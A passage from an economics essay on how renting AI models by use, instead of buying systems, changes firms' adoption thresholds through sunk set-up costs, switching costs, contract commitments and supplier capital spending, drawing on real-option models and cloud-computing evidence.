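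Client/server technology was also immature at first. Basic programming tools were hard to find, networks were less reliable than mainframes, and programmers who understood the new systems cost more to employ. These problems eased in the early 1990s, when tools improved and more people learned to use them. Falling hardware prices may have encouraged delay too, since a buyer who expects a much cheaper machine next year gains by waiting, even without uncertainty.

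### What renting the machine would change

These cases suggest that usage pricing should speed up AI adoption most where a firm can use a model without changing much else. Feigenbaum and Gross mention that American farmers adopted hybrid seed corn quickly where it suited local conditions because it required no great change in how they farmed. A clerk who uses a language model to summarise contracts is in a similar position, as long as other people receive the same kind of summary as before. A firm that wants the model to approve the contracts has to decide who checks its work, what happens when it is wrong, and how its decisions reach the accounts. That is closer to replacing telephone operators, and the rental fee covers none of these changes. The old reason for firms to be cautious with their own money should therefore last longest in the uses that need the most reorganisation.

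Renting should also help small firms more than large ones. Small manufacturers gained access to electricity when utilities began selling it. Danish firms, by contrast, had to buy their robots, and those with robots were on average 2.6 times as large as those without. But if AI's set-up costs are mostly fixed, large firms can still spread them over more work. A persistent gap in adoption between large and small firms would then be a sign that set-up costs are high, although large firms may also differ in other ways that affect adoption.

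New firms and new departments should gain more from AI than established ones, as new factories did from electricity. Bresnahan and Greenstein's study could not test this for computing, because it left out organisations that had never owned a mainframe. An established firm may rationally keep software that works because it has already paid for it, just as factories kept their steam engines. This advantage is smaller when workers do the task, because wages are mostly an avoidable cost.

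Measures of adoption may rise well before results do. A factory counted as electrified even if it had put a motor in the basement and left every shaft in place. Similarly, a firm that has bought access to a model may have changed very little of its work, and could stop using it at almost no cost.

Earlier automation is a poorer guide to how much reorganisation will cost this time, because language models may be able to do some of the reorganising, which electric motors and telephone switches could not. Much of the work that delayed client/server computing was programming, and language models can write software. If they can do a good part of that work, the sunk cost of adopting them will fall along with the cost of the equipment. They can do less about the other obstacles in these cases, such as persuading regulators, retraining staff and teaching customers a new way to make a call.

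## What renting AI by the use does to the adoption threshold

In the invoice example, the freedom to stop renting removes the reason to wait, but a small set-up cost brings it back.

### Renting the invoice system

Suppose the supplier rents out the invoice system for 9.09 a year, due at the start of each year, instead of selling it for 100. At 10% interest, renting it forever would cost the same in present value as buying it.

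The system brings in 11 in the first year, of which the firm keeps 1.91 after the rent. If the news at the end of the year is good, the system brings in 16 a year from then on and the firm keeps 6.91 a year, which is worth 76 at that point. If the news is bad, the system would bring in only 6 a year, less than the rent, so the firm stops renting. An even chance of gaining 76 next year is worth 34.5 today, and the first year's 1.91 brings the total to 36.5.

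| | If the news is good | If the news is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | 71 | −29 | 21 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 69.1 | 0 | 34.5 |
| Rent now | 71 | 1.9 | 36.5 |

*All figures are gains in today's money.*

Renting and buying give the same result when the news is good. When the news is bad, a firm that rented is 1.9 ahead, while a firm that bought is 29 behind. Renting is therefore worth 15.45 more on average, which equals the expected cost of a mistake under Bernanke's rule. The firm no longer gains by waiting and should rent at once.

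This holds only if renting costs nothing to set up. Suppose the firm must also connect the system to its accounts and train its clerks, and cannot recover that spending. If it starts now, it pays the set-up cost for certain. If it waits, it pays a year later and only if the news is good, so each 1 of set-up cost amounts to 0.45 on average in today's money. Each 1 of set-up cost therefore reduces the advantage of starting now by 0.55, and a set-up cost of 3.5 cancels the full advantage of 1.91. Above 3.5, the firm should wait, even though it could return the system at any time.

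The highest set-up cost the firm should accept, 3.5, is less than five months' rent. By Humlum's figures, Danish firms spent about twice as much on installing robots as on the robots themselves. The limit is this low because the firm keeps little after rent in the first year and so loses little by waiting. In this example, it should start at once if the set-up cost is below 1.83 times what it keeps in that year. If the system brought in 20 in the first year instead of 11, the firm would keep 10.91 and could accept a set-up cost of up to 20.

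A lower rent also raises the limit on the set-up cost. At half the rent, 4.55 a year, the system would be worth keeping even after bad news, and the firm should start at once if the set-up cost is about 25 or less.

### One threshold for starting and another for quitting

Firms usually learn about a technology gradually, and a firm that stops using one can start again later. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, modelled a firm that can enter and leave a market as often as it likes, paying a cost each time, while the market price keeps changing. Four quantities describe the firm's situation, and each has a counterpart in rented AI.

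| Symbol | In Dixit's model | For a firm renting a language model |
|---|---|---|
| P | Price of a year's output | Value of the work the model does in a year |
| w | Running cost | Token bill, and staff time spent checking the model's work |
| k | Cost of entering | Set-up cost |
| l | Cost of leaving | Cost of ending a contract or moving the work back to people |

P moves as the technology's value did in McDonald and Siegel's model, with average growth μ and volatility σ, and r is again the discount rate. A firm that has not adopted owns only the right to start. That right is worth

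V₀(P) = BP^β

where B is a constant and β is the same root as before. A firm that has adopted owns a stream of profits and the right to quit:

V₁(P) = P/(r − μ) − w/r + AP^(−α)

The first two terms are what the firm would earn if it ran the technology forever. The last term is the value of the right to quit, where A is another constant and −α is the negative root of the quadratic equation that gave β. The negative root applies because the right to quit becomes more valuable as the technology's value falls.

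The firm starts when P rises to a level P_H and quits when P falls to a lower level P_L. Value matching holds at both:

V₁(P_H) − V₀(P_H) = k

V₁(P_L) − V₀(P_L) = −l

Smooth pasting also holds at both thresholds, which gives four equations for the four unknowns A, B, P_H and P_L. No simple formula solves them, so Dixit solved them numerically. The adoption threshold P_H always lies above w + rk, the running cost plus interest on the entry cost. The exit threshold P_L always lies below w − rl, the running cost minus interest on the exit cost.

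In Dixit's main example, w is 1, k is 4, l is zero, the discount rate is 2.5%, the volatility is 10% and there is no drift. The firm starts when P rises to 1.47 and quits when it falls to 0.77. With P at 1.47, running the technology forever would be worth 18.7 and the right to quit adds 3.9, for a total of 22.5. The right to start later is worth 18.5, so starting gains the firm 4, equal to the entry cost. With P at 0.77, running the technology forever would lose 9.4, but the right to quit is worth 12.4. Staying is worth 3.0, the same as leaving with the right to return.

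The range from 0.77 to 1.47 is the inaction band, in which a firm without the technology does not adopt it and a firm with it does not quit. If the value rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and falls back to 1.2, a firm that adopted during the rise keeps the technology, although it would not have adopted at 1.2. Economists call this hysteresis, a lasting effect of a temporary change.

The table gives the solution for smaller entry costs, with everything else the same. The full cost is the running cost plus interest on the entry cost. A firm that faced no uncertainty would start as soon as the value reached the full cost.

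| Entry cost (k) | Full cost | Adoption threshold | Quitting threshold | Width of the inaction band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.47 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| 0.04 | 1.001 | 1.07 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the entry cost falls by 90%, about two-fifths of the band between the adoption and exit thresholds remains. The firm still waits to adopt until the value is 15% above its full cost, and it does not quit until the value is 13% below its running cost. A 99% cut leaves about a fifth of the band.

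Usage pricing also turns the price of the equipment into a running cost, which these figures leave out. If the supplier takes 3.6 off the entry cost and instead charges a yearly fee of 0.09, the interest on 3.6, the firm's full cost is still 1.10. Its adoption threshold falls from 1.47 to 1.27, and its quitting threshold rises from 0.77 to 0.95. A firm that rents can stop paying the fee by quitting, whereas a buyer can't recover a sunk price, so the renter starts somewhat sooner and quits a good deal sooner.

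### Why a small sunk cost has a large effect

A firm that has not adopted a technology worth slightly more than its running cost loses the difference each year until the gap closes. A small gap costs little per year and also tends to close sooner. With a volatility of 10%, the technology's value typically takes about three months to move by 5%, a year to move by 10% and four years to move by 20%. A 20% gap therefore costs twice as much per year as a 10% gap and lasts about four times as long, so the total loss is about eight times as large.

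The firm should tolerate the gap until the loss it expects is as large as the sunk cost it avoids by doing nothing. Because the loss grows with the cube of the gap, the tolerable gap grows only with the cube root of the sunk cost. When the sunk cost is small, the width of the band is approximately

P_H − P_L ≈ (6σ²w²(k + l))^(1/3)

For the entry costs of 4, 0.4 and 0.04 in the table, this approximation gives 0.62, 0.29 and 0.13, which is rough for the largest cost and accurate for the others. Cutting the sunk cost to an eighth halves the width of the band, and cutting it to a thousandth reduces the width to a tenth. In *Analytical Approximations in Models of Hysteresis*, Dixit (1991) developed approximate solutions to explain why hysteresis matters even when irreversibility is slight. He also applied them to firms that pay a small cost whenever they change a price, and found a hundred times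 more hysteresis than earlier economists had assumed.

In the formula, doubling the volatility widens the band as much as quadrupling the sunk cost. So if usage pricing removes three-quarters of a firm's sunk cost, but the value of AI to the firm is twice as volatile as that of the equipment it used to buy, the band is as wide as before. This trade-off depends on how the value moves. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, examines a much broader class of processes. It confirms that the band tends to widen with the sunk cost, but finds that the effect of volatility depends on the type of uncertainty.

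Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, consider a firm that can recover everything it invests. They point out that complete reversibility is equivalent to renting at a fixed price with no fee for ending the contract. Uncertainty then doesn't affect the decision, because the firm only compares this year's revenue with this year's rent and needs no forecast.

In their example, a firm pays $1 million for equipment that makes 10 million units a year, and the interest rate is 10%, so interest comes to one cent per unit. If the firm can always resell the equipment for what it paid, it should invest whenever the price is above one cent and sell whenever it is below. If it can recover only 98% of the money, it should wait until the price reaches 1.2 cents to invest and sell at 0.8 cents. If it can recover nothing, the formula gives an adoption threshold of about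 1.4 cents. Losing 2% of the money raises the threshold nearly half as much as losing all of it, and a firm that recovers half should wait for almost the same price as one that recovers none.

Davis and Cairns conclude that slightly irreversible investments have much in common with completely irreversible ones and nothing in common with reversible ones. "Nothing in common" is too strong as a guide to how firms will behave. In Dixit's example, a firm with a tenth of the entry cost adopts at a value of 1.17 instead of 1.47, and many technologies will be worth something between the two. But Davis and Cairns are right that a firm's caution does not shrink in proportion to its sunk cost. For a firm renting AI, the first few thousand dollars of set-up cost therefore add more to its caution than the next few thousand.

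### What firms pay for the freedom to stop

Dixit remarked that a firm may accept a higher running cost in return for a lower sunk cost, and usage pricing offers that trade. In the model, a firm that has not yet adopted would be equally well off with an entry cost of 4 and a running cost of 1, or with an entry cost of 0.4 and a running cost of 1.16. The interest saved on the entry cost accounts for 0.09 of the additional 0.16. The other 0.07 is what the firm would pay to be able to try the technology and abandon it cheaply.

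Suppliers can charge for the freedom to stop renting. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, note that renting computer hardware costs more per unit than buying it. Dropbox, a file-storage company founded in 2007, kept its customers' files on Amazon's computers until 2015, then moved them to its own to save money. By then it knew it had a large business, so the freedom to stop was worth much less to it.

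Falling token prices make adoption more attractive but do not remove the option premium. Suppose the firm that summarises 100,000 contracts a year for $4,800 with Claude Fable 5.2 also has to spend $19,200 on set-up. The set-up cost is four times the annual bill, as in Dixit's main example. With the same discount rate and volatility, the firm should start when the summaries are worth about $7,000 a year, 33% above its full cost, and quit if their value falls below about $3,700 a year.

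If the small model GPT-6 Luna could do the work equally well, the annual bill would be $60. The firm should then start when the summaries are worth about $840 a year and quit only when they are worth less than about $40. The adoption threshold has fallen by 88%, so many more firms would adopt. But the threshold is now 56% above the full cost of $540, the same percentage as in McDonald and Siegel's model, in which the firm can never quit. The percentages match because a firm with almost no running cost saves almost nothing by quitting. As tokens become very cheap, renting a model once again starts to resemble buying a machine, because nearly all of the cost is the set-up.

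Few firms would have a running cost as low as $60. If a clerk spent ten seconds checking each summary, the checking would take nearly 280 hours a year. That cost is avoidable and does not fall with the price of tokens, so it makes the decision more reversible. A firm that stops checking saves the money, but a larger share of its remaining cost is sunk, so it would save less by quitting if the work turned out badly.

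Dixit's model probably overstates how long firms will keep using unprofitable AI, since it assumes that a firm that quits must pay the full entry cost to return. That assumption suits a mine or factory that decays when idle, but a firm that stops using a model still has the software that connects to it, at least until the supplier withdraws the model or the firm's own systems change. If the firm could pause and restart for free, it would stop whenever the value fell below the running cost, so the lower half of the band would disappear. It would still hesitate before starting, but with an entry cost of 0.4, the adoption threshold would fall from 1.17 to 1.11, or from 15% to 10% above the full cost.

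The firm also pays the set-up cost only once, however many contracts the system handles. Once the system works, using it more costs only tokens and checking, and the firm can reverse the increase the next day. The simple comparison in Davis and Cairns's reversible case then applies, and uncertainty is no reason to wait. Usage pricing therefore speeds up the expansion of an existing use more than the start of a new one, unless the additional work needs its own integration or testing.

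### What happened when firms could rent

*Investment and Subjective Uncertainty* (Bloom, Davis and colleagues, 2022) compares owned and rented machines, which the earlier studies of uncertainty did not do. It uses a compulsory US Census Bureau survey that in 2016 asked managers of manufacturing plants for five possible figures for their 2017 sales, from lowest to highest, and the probability of each. About 25,000 plants gave usable answers. The spread of the five figures measures the manager's uncertainty, and managers with a wider spread also made larger forecasting errors.

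A two-standard-deviation rise in uncertainty was associated with a fall in investment of about 6%. In comparisons of plants within the same industry, however, the same rise was associated with about 12% more spending on rented capital, relative to the average plant. Bloom and colleagues explain that renting usually costs more per week, though a firm can generally return rented capital at no cost. They also expected plants facing more uncertainty to use more temporary workers, but that estimate was too close to zero to distinguish from no effect.

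This is the most direct evidence that uncertain firms will pay more for something they can return. However, it is a correlation from a single survey, and there are other possible explanations. For example, a plant with an unpredictable future may find it harder to borrow, and so rent because it cannot afford to buy.

Cloud computing, in which firms rent storage, processing and software over the internet, is the closest precedent for usage pricing of AI. In *Economies Before Scale*, Jin and McElheran (2025) followed more than 26,000 American manufacturing plants a year from 2006 to 2014, including many that were no more than five years old. These young plants were more likely to survive if they spent more on information technology from outside suppliers, and less likely to survive if they invested more in their own computers. Those that invested more in their own computers and survived got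 good returns from them.

Jin and McElheran also tested whether these results came from uncertainty or from young plants being small or short of money, and found that uncertainty explained them better. Even older plants gained more from outside suppliers when they faced more uncertainty. New plants belonging to established companies gained from outside suppliers only in industries new to the company, where it would know least. The gains for young plants appeared only after 2009, when suppliers had developed cloud services suitable for businesses, though Jin and McElheran could not separate cloud spending from other purchased services.

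*Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis, 2025) studies 8,251 British firms between 2008 and 2015. Firms that adopt cloud services may be growing anyway, so the paper uses the spread of fibre broadband to isolate the effect of the cloud. Fibre reached different telephone exchanges in different years, and its speed falls sharply with distance from the exchange, so some firms could use cloud services well before others for reasons unrelated to their prospects.

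Among firms that were ten years old or younger in 2008, cloud adoption increased employment by about 14% a year and sales by about 16%. The average young firm had fewer than 20 employees, so these are large percentages of a small base. Older firms did not grow in employment or sales. Their IT investment per employee fell by 48% when they adopted, while young firms' investment did not change significantly. Older firms apparently used the cloud to replace equipment they would otherwise have bought, while young firms used it to do more than they could before.

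Young firms were nonetheless less likely than older ones to use cloud services (17% compared with 24%). If buying equipment had been the only obstacle, young firms should have been the first to adopt. DeStefano and colleagues do not measure what held young firms back, but their figures are consistent with a remaining fixed cost that larger firms can spread over more work.

Renting also made investors willing to try more projects. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power in 2006, so internet start-ups no longer had to buy servers before they knew whether they had any customers. Ewens and colleagues compared start-ups in the sectors that benefited most with start-ups in other sectors, before and after 2006. In the sectors that benefited, the first round of funding from venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, shrank by 20%. Each venture capitalist made nearly twice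 as many first investments per year, without a matching rise in second investments.

Start-ups in these sectors were more likely to fail, but those that received a second round rose in value by nearly 20% more between rounds than comparable start-ups elsewhere. Ewens and colleagues infer that investors were backing more companies that would probably fail but would be worth a great deal if they succeeded. Start-ups that survived for three years or more raised as much money in total as before. Renting had let investors put off the large payments until they knew more, but it had not made a successful company cheaper to build.

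This closely resembles the rented invoice system, where the firm starts at once because it can stop if the news is bad. In the sectors that benefited from Amazon's service, the low price of each trial also made investors less likely to take a seat on a start-up's board, which is their main way of supervising it after they invest. Ewens and colleagues argue that investors could make many small bets profitable only by spending less effort on each. A firm that runs dozens of cheap AI projects has the same incentive to supervise each one less, and its managers may notice a problem too late to benefit from being able to stop.

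## Set-up costs, lock-in and supplier commitments under usage pricing

Even a small sunk cost gives a firm a reason to hesitate before renting a model. How much it should hesitate depends on how much it must spend before the model does useful work and how much of that spending it would lose by stopping.

### What the token bill leaves out

*The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026) describes a real case much like the invoice example. It draws on interviews with managers responsible for 51 AI deployments that had produced measurable value. One deployment was at an American logistics company that receives more than 100,000 repair invoices a year by email, fax and telephone. Seven employees used to process them by hand. Now a program reads each invoice, a language model rented through Microsoft's cloud matches its contents to the company's categories, and two employees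 handle the rest.

The system took eight weeks to build, and much of the work had little to do with the model. The company first had to cut down its 750 invoice templates, most of which were repetitive. Employees who knew the invoices reviewed thousands of the system's answers and explained every mistake, on top of their normal jobs. The president checked progress every week, and two junior IT staff worked on the project from the first day so that the company could later run the system without outside help.

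When Pereira and colleagues asked what had been hardest, 77% of the difficulties reported concerned change management, data quality or the redesign of work. This figure is a share of answers and doesn't measure spending. They interviewed only people whose projects had succeeded, so the sample omits firms that spent as much and gave up. Of the successful projects, 61% followed at least one failed project, whose cost may never appear in the later project's accounts.

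The same kind of project can cost very different amounts in different firms. One technology company launched a new customer support system in six months. A manager at a large bank said such projects take several years, so a cheaper model would do little for the bank.

PYMNTS (2026), a trade publication, reports a survey in which executives named integration with existing systems as the biggest obstacle to using AI, ahead of data quality. This seems to conflict with the study by Pereira and colleagues, in which managers called the technology the easiest part. Managers who have finished a project may remember the disagreements better than the technical work, and connecting a model to a firm's systems often forces the firm to settle how the work should be done. Neither source gives a cost for integration.

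Spending forecasts give only a rough idea of how set-up costs compare with spending on the models themselves. The research company Gartner (2026) expected buyers to spend $585.5 billion on AI services in 2026 and $32.6 billion on AI models, a ratio of eighteen to one. AI services probably include a lot besides setting up rented models, so the ratio for a firm like the logistics company could be much lower.

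Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, estimated how much up-front spending a deployment could recover. They modelled security operations centres, where analysts examine alerts about possible attacks on an organisation's computers, and simulated the centres' costs with and without a range of language models. Most combinations of model and price lost money. Even with the most accurate models and little uncertainty about their performance, a centre could be confident of recovering up-front spending only up to about 10% of its usual operating costs.

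That limit rose to between 80% and 90% if the model worked with full autonomy, but only to 20% if the cost of redoing wrong answers was removed. A firm that wants to justify a large set-up cost therefore has a strong incentive to stop people checking the model's work. Pereira and colleagues found the same pattern in practice, with a median productivity gain of 71% where people reviewed only exceptions and 30% where they approved every output. However, firms tended to choose the lighter checks for tasks where mistakes were easy to fix.

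### How much of the set-up cost is sunk

A firm that gives up AI altogether loses more of its set-up spending than one that only changes models.

| Set-up cost | If the firm stops using AI | If the firm changes model or supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting the model to the firm's systems | Lost | Mostly kept |
| Cleaning data and documenting the work | Partly kept, because staff can use better records | Kept |
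| Writing and refining instructions for the model | Lost | Partly repeated |
| Testing | Lost | Test cases kept, tests repeated |
| Security and legal review | Lost, unless other uses need it | Partly repeated for a new supplier |
| Training staff | Mostly lost | Mostly kept |
| Redesigning jobs and procedures | Lost, and restoring the old ones costs more | Mostly kept |

The logistics company's shorter list of templates would still help if people went back to entering invoices by hand, so the money it spent on the templates is not entirely sunk. Redesigned jobs would not help in that case, and a firm that has moved five of its seven clerks elsewhere would have to pay again to undo the change.

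Unlike the other items, a security review can serve several uses. Pereira and colleagues describe a large bank that wanted a model in Google's cloud to work out what callers needed. The bank replaces names, account numbers and dollar amounts in what the customer says with invented ones before sending it to the model, and its own software restores the real details in the reply. Building such protections took years, and most of the cost came before the first use. Later uses rely on the same software, contracts and archives.

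Suppose the security work costs 300 and each use of AI would gain the bank 100 after the costs of that use. One use would not cover the cost of the security work, but four would. Once the bank has paid for the security work, it should adopt any further use that covers its own costs. A firm may therefore wait a long time before its first use of AI and then add others quickly.

### Tasks too small to automate

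Fixed costs also rule out automating some tasks entirely. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated which visual tasks, such as inspecting products or reading scans, American firms could automate for less than they would pay people to do them. They put the engineering cost of a complete system at $1.765 million, plus $242,840 a year for maintenance. They put the cost of a bare-bones system at $165,000 plus $122,840 a year, assuming that an existing model can almost do the job and that data and computing are free.

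Their example is a bakery whose five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. Automating the checks would save about $14,000 a year, worth $64,000 in today's money over the five years they expect a system to last. Over the same period, engineering costs about $720,000 for the bare-bones system and about $2.9 million for the complete one. The bakery would need more than 50 bakers to justify the bare-bones system and more than 200 to justify the complete one.

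Firms building their own complete systems would find it worthwhile to automate tasks that account for 23% of the pay for visual work across the economy. With a bare-bones system, the share would be 49%. If a single system could do each task for the whole country, it would be 88%, because so many employers would share the engineering cost.

Svanberg and colleagues doubted that selling AI as a service would soon achieve this. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound scans. Suppliers have to persuade firms one by one, and firms may refuse to hand over the data needed to adapt a model. In Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, members of the team predicted that firms would first automate the tasks already worth automating, and that further automation would be slower and depend on new business models or large falls in cost.

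Renting out language models is such a business model, and these models handle unfamiliar tasks better than the vision systems in the study. Svanberg and colleagues recognised this difference but expected that many firms would still need to adapt language models to their own specialised knowledge. A follow-up paper, *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), suggests an even larger effect of sharing. Firms acting alone would automate work accounting for 10.8% of the pay for visual tasks, but this would rise to 96.7% if each narrowly defined industry shared its systems. The new model counts only the part of each task that the system takes over, so its 10.8% is not comparable with the earlier 23%.

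Both studies count the cost of developing a shared system once but leave out what each firm must pay to connect it to its own work, a cost that matters a great deal for rented AI. In the bakery example, a supplier could recover the $2.9 million from about 45 similar bakeries if each paid its full savings. If every bakery also had to spend $20,000 on cameras, records and training, the supplier would need about 66. If each had to spend $64,000, no number of customers would be enough. The estimates of 88% and 96.7% are therefore better read as upper limits, and a firm's set-up cost determines how close a rented model can come to them.

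### Moving to another model

A firm that finds a better or cheaper model faces a switching cost, the cost of moving from one model or supplier to another. Moving the data is often a small part of it. The 100,000 contracts in the earlier example come to less than two gigabytes of plain text. Testing whether the new model works as well usually costs more. Models respond differently to the same instructions, so prompts refined for one model may work less well with another. Tests designed around one model's usual mistakes may miss those of its replacement.

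Suppose rewriting the prompts and repeating the tests for the contract summaries costs $5,000, and the firm pays $4,800 a year for tokens. A rival supplier that charges 20% less would save it $960 a year, so switching would take more than five years to pay for itself. The current supplier can keep charging 25% more than its rival without losing this customer. A firm with ten times as many contracts would recover the $5,000 in about six months. Because most of the switching cost is fixed, it discourages small users from switching more than large ones.

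Even the small firm should switch if the price difference is big enough. GPT-6 Luna would cut the bill to $60 and repay the $5,000 in about thirteen months, if its summaries were good enough. But the firm has to pay for most of the tests to find out whether they are.

Suppliers retire old models, and a firm that rents one cannot keep running it the way a factory could keep running an old steam engine. The firm must either test a replacement on the supplier's schedule or stop using AI for that task. A firm that would have kept a barely useful system going may drop it then to avoid the new round of testing.

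In Pereira and colleagues' sample, the choice of model made no real difference in 42% of deployments, mattered moderately in 39% and was critical in 19%. The choice mattered more for harder tasks. For routine work, such as sorting customer queries, 71% of deployments could have used any leading model and none depended on a particular one. For advanced work, such as complex programming or checking regulatory compliance, only 18% could have done so and 35% depended on the model they had.

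Switching costs are likely to be higher for agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions with other software. A firm has to decide which systems an agent may enter, what it may change and when it must ask a person. If the firm builds these rules with one supplier's tools, it has to rebuild and retest them to switch platforms. Testing is also harder because an agent can reach the same result by many routes and an early mistake may affect everything after it.

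Some firms pay more at the start so they can switch models more cheaply later. They build a gateway, a layer of software between their own programs and the models, which sends each request to whichever model suits it. A communications company in the Stanford sample uses Claude, OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama this way, and it can add or replace a model without rebuilding its customer support system. Because the gateway is a sunk cost, it makes most sense for a firm that has many uses of AI or expects prices and quality to keep changing.

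Language models may also be lowering switching costs, since much of the work of switching is programming. A retailer that had built a system on a specialised supplier's product used Claude to rebuild the code, then cancelled the supplier's contract. A financial technology company used a coding agent to move millions of lines of old data-processing code to a new design within weeks. Both examples come from a sample chosen for success, but they involve the kind of work that kept companies on mainframes in the early 1990s.

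### What European law changes

The European Union has tried to lower switching costs through its Data Act, which sets rules for moving between cloud providers. According to *EU Data Act Makes Cloud Portability Mandatory* (Chizhik, 2026), the main rules have applied since 12 September 2025. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge customers for switching, including for transferring data out.

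These transfer fees are usually a small part of the cost of leaving for a firm that rents a language model. A law can make a supplier hand over the firm's data but cannot make another model respond to the same prompts in the same way. The rules should help more where a firm keeps large archives, recordings or images with its AI supplier, because transfer fees may then be what stops it from switching.

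It is less clear whether a customer can leave a fixed-term contract early. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, the Act might entitle customers to end any contract, or only to have their data moved. The proposed amendments include a provision on penalties for early termination. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) reported in June that the EU's Council and Parliament were still negotiating the changes. The European Law Institute's *ELI Response Proposed Revisions to the Digital Omnibus* lists clearer customer rights and a clearer provision on charges among the most urgent revisions to the switching rules.

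Another proposal would exempt some custom-made services from the switching duties if the contract dates from before 12 September 2025. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the exemption would not cover the gradual removal of switching charges.

Whether customers can leave fixed-term contracts early without penalty matters because suppliers give discounts in return for commitment. If every customer could leave a one-year contract after six months without penalty, the commitment would be worth little to the supplier, and the discount would probably shrink.

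### Discounts that bring commitment back

Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview* lists three ways to pay for OpenAI's models through its cloud. A firm can pay by the token, reserve a fixed amount of capacity, or wait up to 24 hours for replies at half the usual price. Reserved capacity is discounted if the firm gives up some of its freedom to cancel.

Microsoft sells this capacity in units, each of which handles a certain flow of tokens. A firm can pay for units by the hour or reserve them for a month or a year. Microsoft advertises savings of up to 64% on the hourly rate for a month's reservation and up to 70% for a year's. *Azure OpenAI PTU vs PAYG*, an independent guide to Microsoft's prices, gives dollar figures for a firm that runs GPT-5 on 15 units.

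| Commitment | Cost per month | Saving on the hourly rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, billed by the hour | $10,800 | – |
| One month | $3,900 | 64% |
| One year | $3,315 | 69% |

The hourly price suits firms that need the capacity briefly. At $1 per unit per hour, a firm that runs its units for more than 260 hours a month, or about eleven days of continuous use, pays less with a monthly commitment.

A firm with steady usage has to choose between committing for a month and committing for a year. The monthly plan costs $585 more per month but lets the firm stop at the end of any month. Over a year the monthly plan costs $46,800 and the yearly plan $39,780. If the firm stops after six months, the monthly plan costs only $23,400. If a firm on the yearly plan gets nothing back for leaving early, the two plans cost the same on average when the chance of stopping halfway is 30%. A firm that thinks the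 chance is higher than that should choose the monthly plan.

The two plans would also cost the same if the monthly price fell by 30% after six months and the yearly price stayed fixed. A price cut is plausible, since Anthropic reduced its token prices by a fifth between its last two versions of Claude Fable. If the monthly price fell by a fifth after six months, the yearly plan would still be slightly cheaper.

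Committing also changes how a firm uses the model. Once it commits for a year, the $39,780 is sunk, much as if the firm had bought a machine, and running more work through its units costs nothing extra until they are full. The firm should then use the model for any task worth more than the cost of checking the results, including some it would never have paid for by the token. It also has less to gain by stopping if the results disappoint.

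Most firms don't have to accept these terms. Redress Compliance, which advises buyers on negotiating contracts, concludes in *Azure OpenAI pricing in 2026* (2026) that at list prices a reservation is rarely cheaper than paying by the token. Firms with low or uncertain use therefore pay little or nothing extra for the freedom to stop. Commitment suits firms that have heavy, steady use or value predictable costs.

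Reservations can restrict a firm's choice of model as well as commit it for a set period. Microsoft's reservations are not specific to one model, but they are sold separately for global and regional services, and a reservation for one does not cover the other. Google Cloud's *Purchase Provisioned Throughput* states that a customer can move reserved capacity between models from the same publisher, such as two versions of Google's Gemini, but not from Gemini to Anthropic's Claude. A firm that has built a gateway to use any supplier therefore loses some of that flexibility when it reserves capacity. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform pricing* also lists one-year and three-year savings plans beside its on-demand prices, and three years is long enough for several generations of models to be released and superseded.

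Buying the hardware is the largest commitment a firm can make. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), a study of what models cost to run, puts the five-year cost of a system of eight specialised Nvidia chips at $1.013 million, including power, cooling and maintenance. It adds that renting may remain cheaper for firms whose use is low or uneven.

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) shows that the cost of running a model on a firm's own machines depends heavily on how busy they are. For one developer's programming work, renting Claude cost $8,785. A dedicated machine on the firm's premises would have cost $10,752, while sharing a machine with other users would have cost only $2,560. Scaled up to 100 developers, renting would cost about $879,000 a month and shared machines about $256,000. The gap is too large to be the price of flexibility alone. Part of it reflects a difference between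 models, since Anthropic does not let firms run Claude on their own machines. The estimate is also based on only one developer and one project.

### Where the sunk cost went

Under usage pricing, suppliers pay for the equipment in advance. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected data on capital spending by the five American companies that build most of the data centres for AI. The totals include some spending on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

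| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

*Billions of dollars, from Wachter and Wachter. The companies have not published forecasts for 2027.*

Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figures from the companies' disclosures about customer contracts, leases and planned capacity. By March 2026, Microsoft alone had signed $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet begun, more than twice the amount nine months earlier.

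Buyers have made no comparable commitment. In July Gartner (2026) forecast that they would spend $23.4 billion on general-purpose generative models in 2026, about a thirtieth of the five companies' capital spending. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because data centres last for years and also serve advertising, search and ordinary cloud computing. But Gartner also warned that usage-based spending puts suppliers under pressure to show that they can keep customers and sustain profits. Suppliers can pass some of this risk back to buyers by offering discounts for one-year and three-year commitments.

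The arrangement makes sense as long as customers leave for different reasons at different times. If one firm stops summarising contracts, the supplier can sell time on the same chips to another, much as an office computer can be resold to a firm in any industry. If AI disappoints most customers at once, a data centre is closer to the steel mill described earlier, whose owner wants to sell when every possible buyer is also in trouble. Wachter and Wachter warn that the five companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in proportion to their spending. The paper uses the companies' investment to infer how much growth they must expect, so it cannot show whether those expectations are right.

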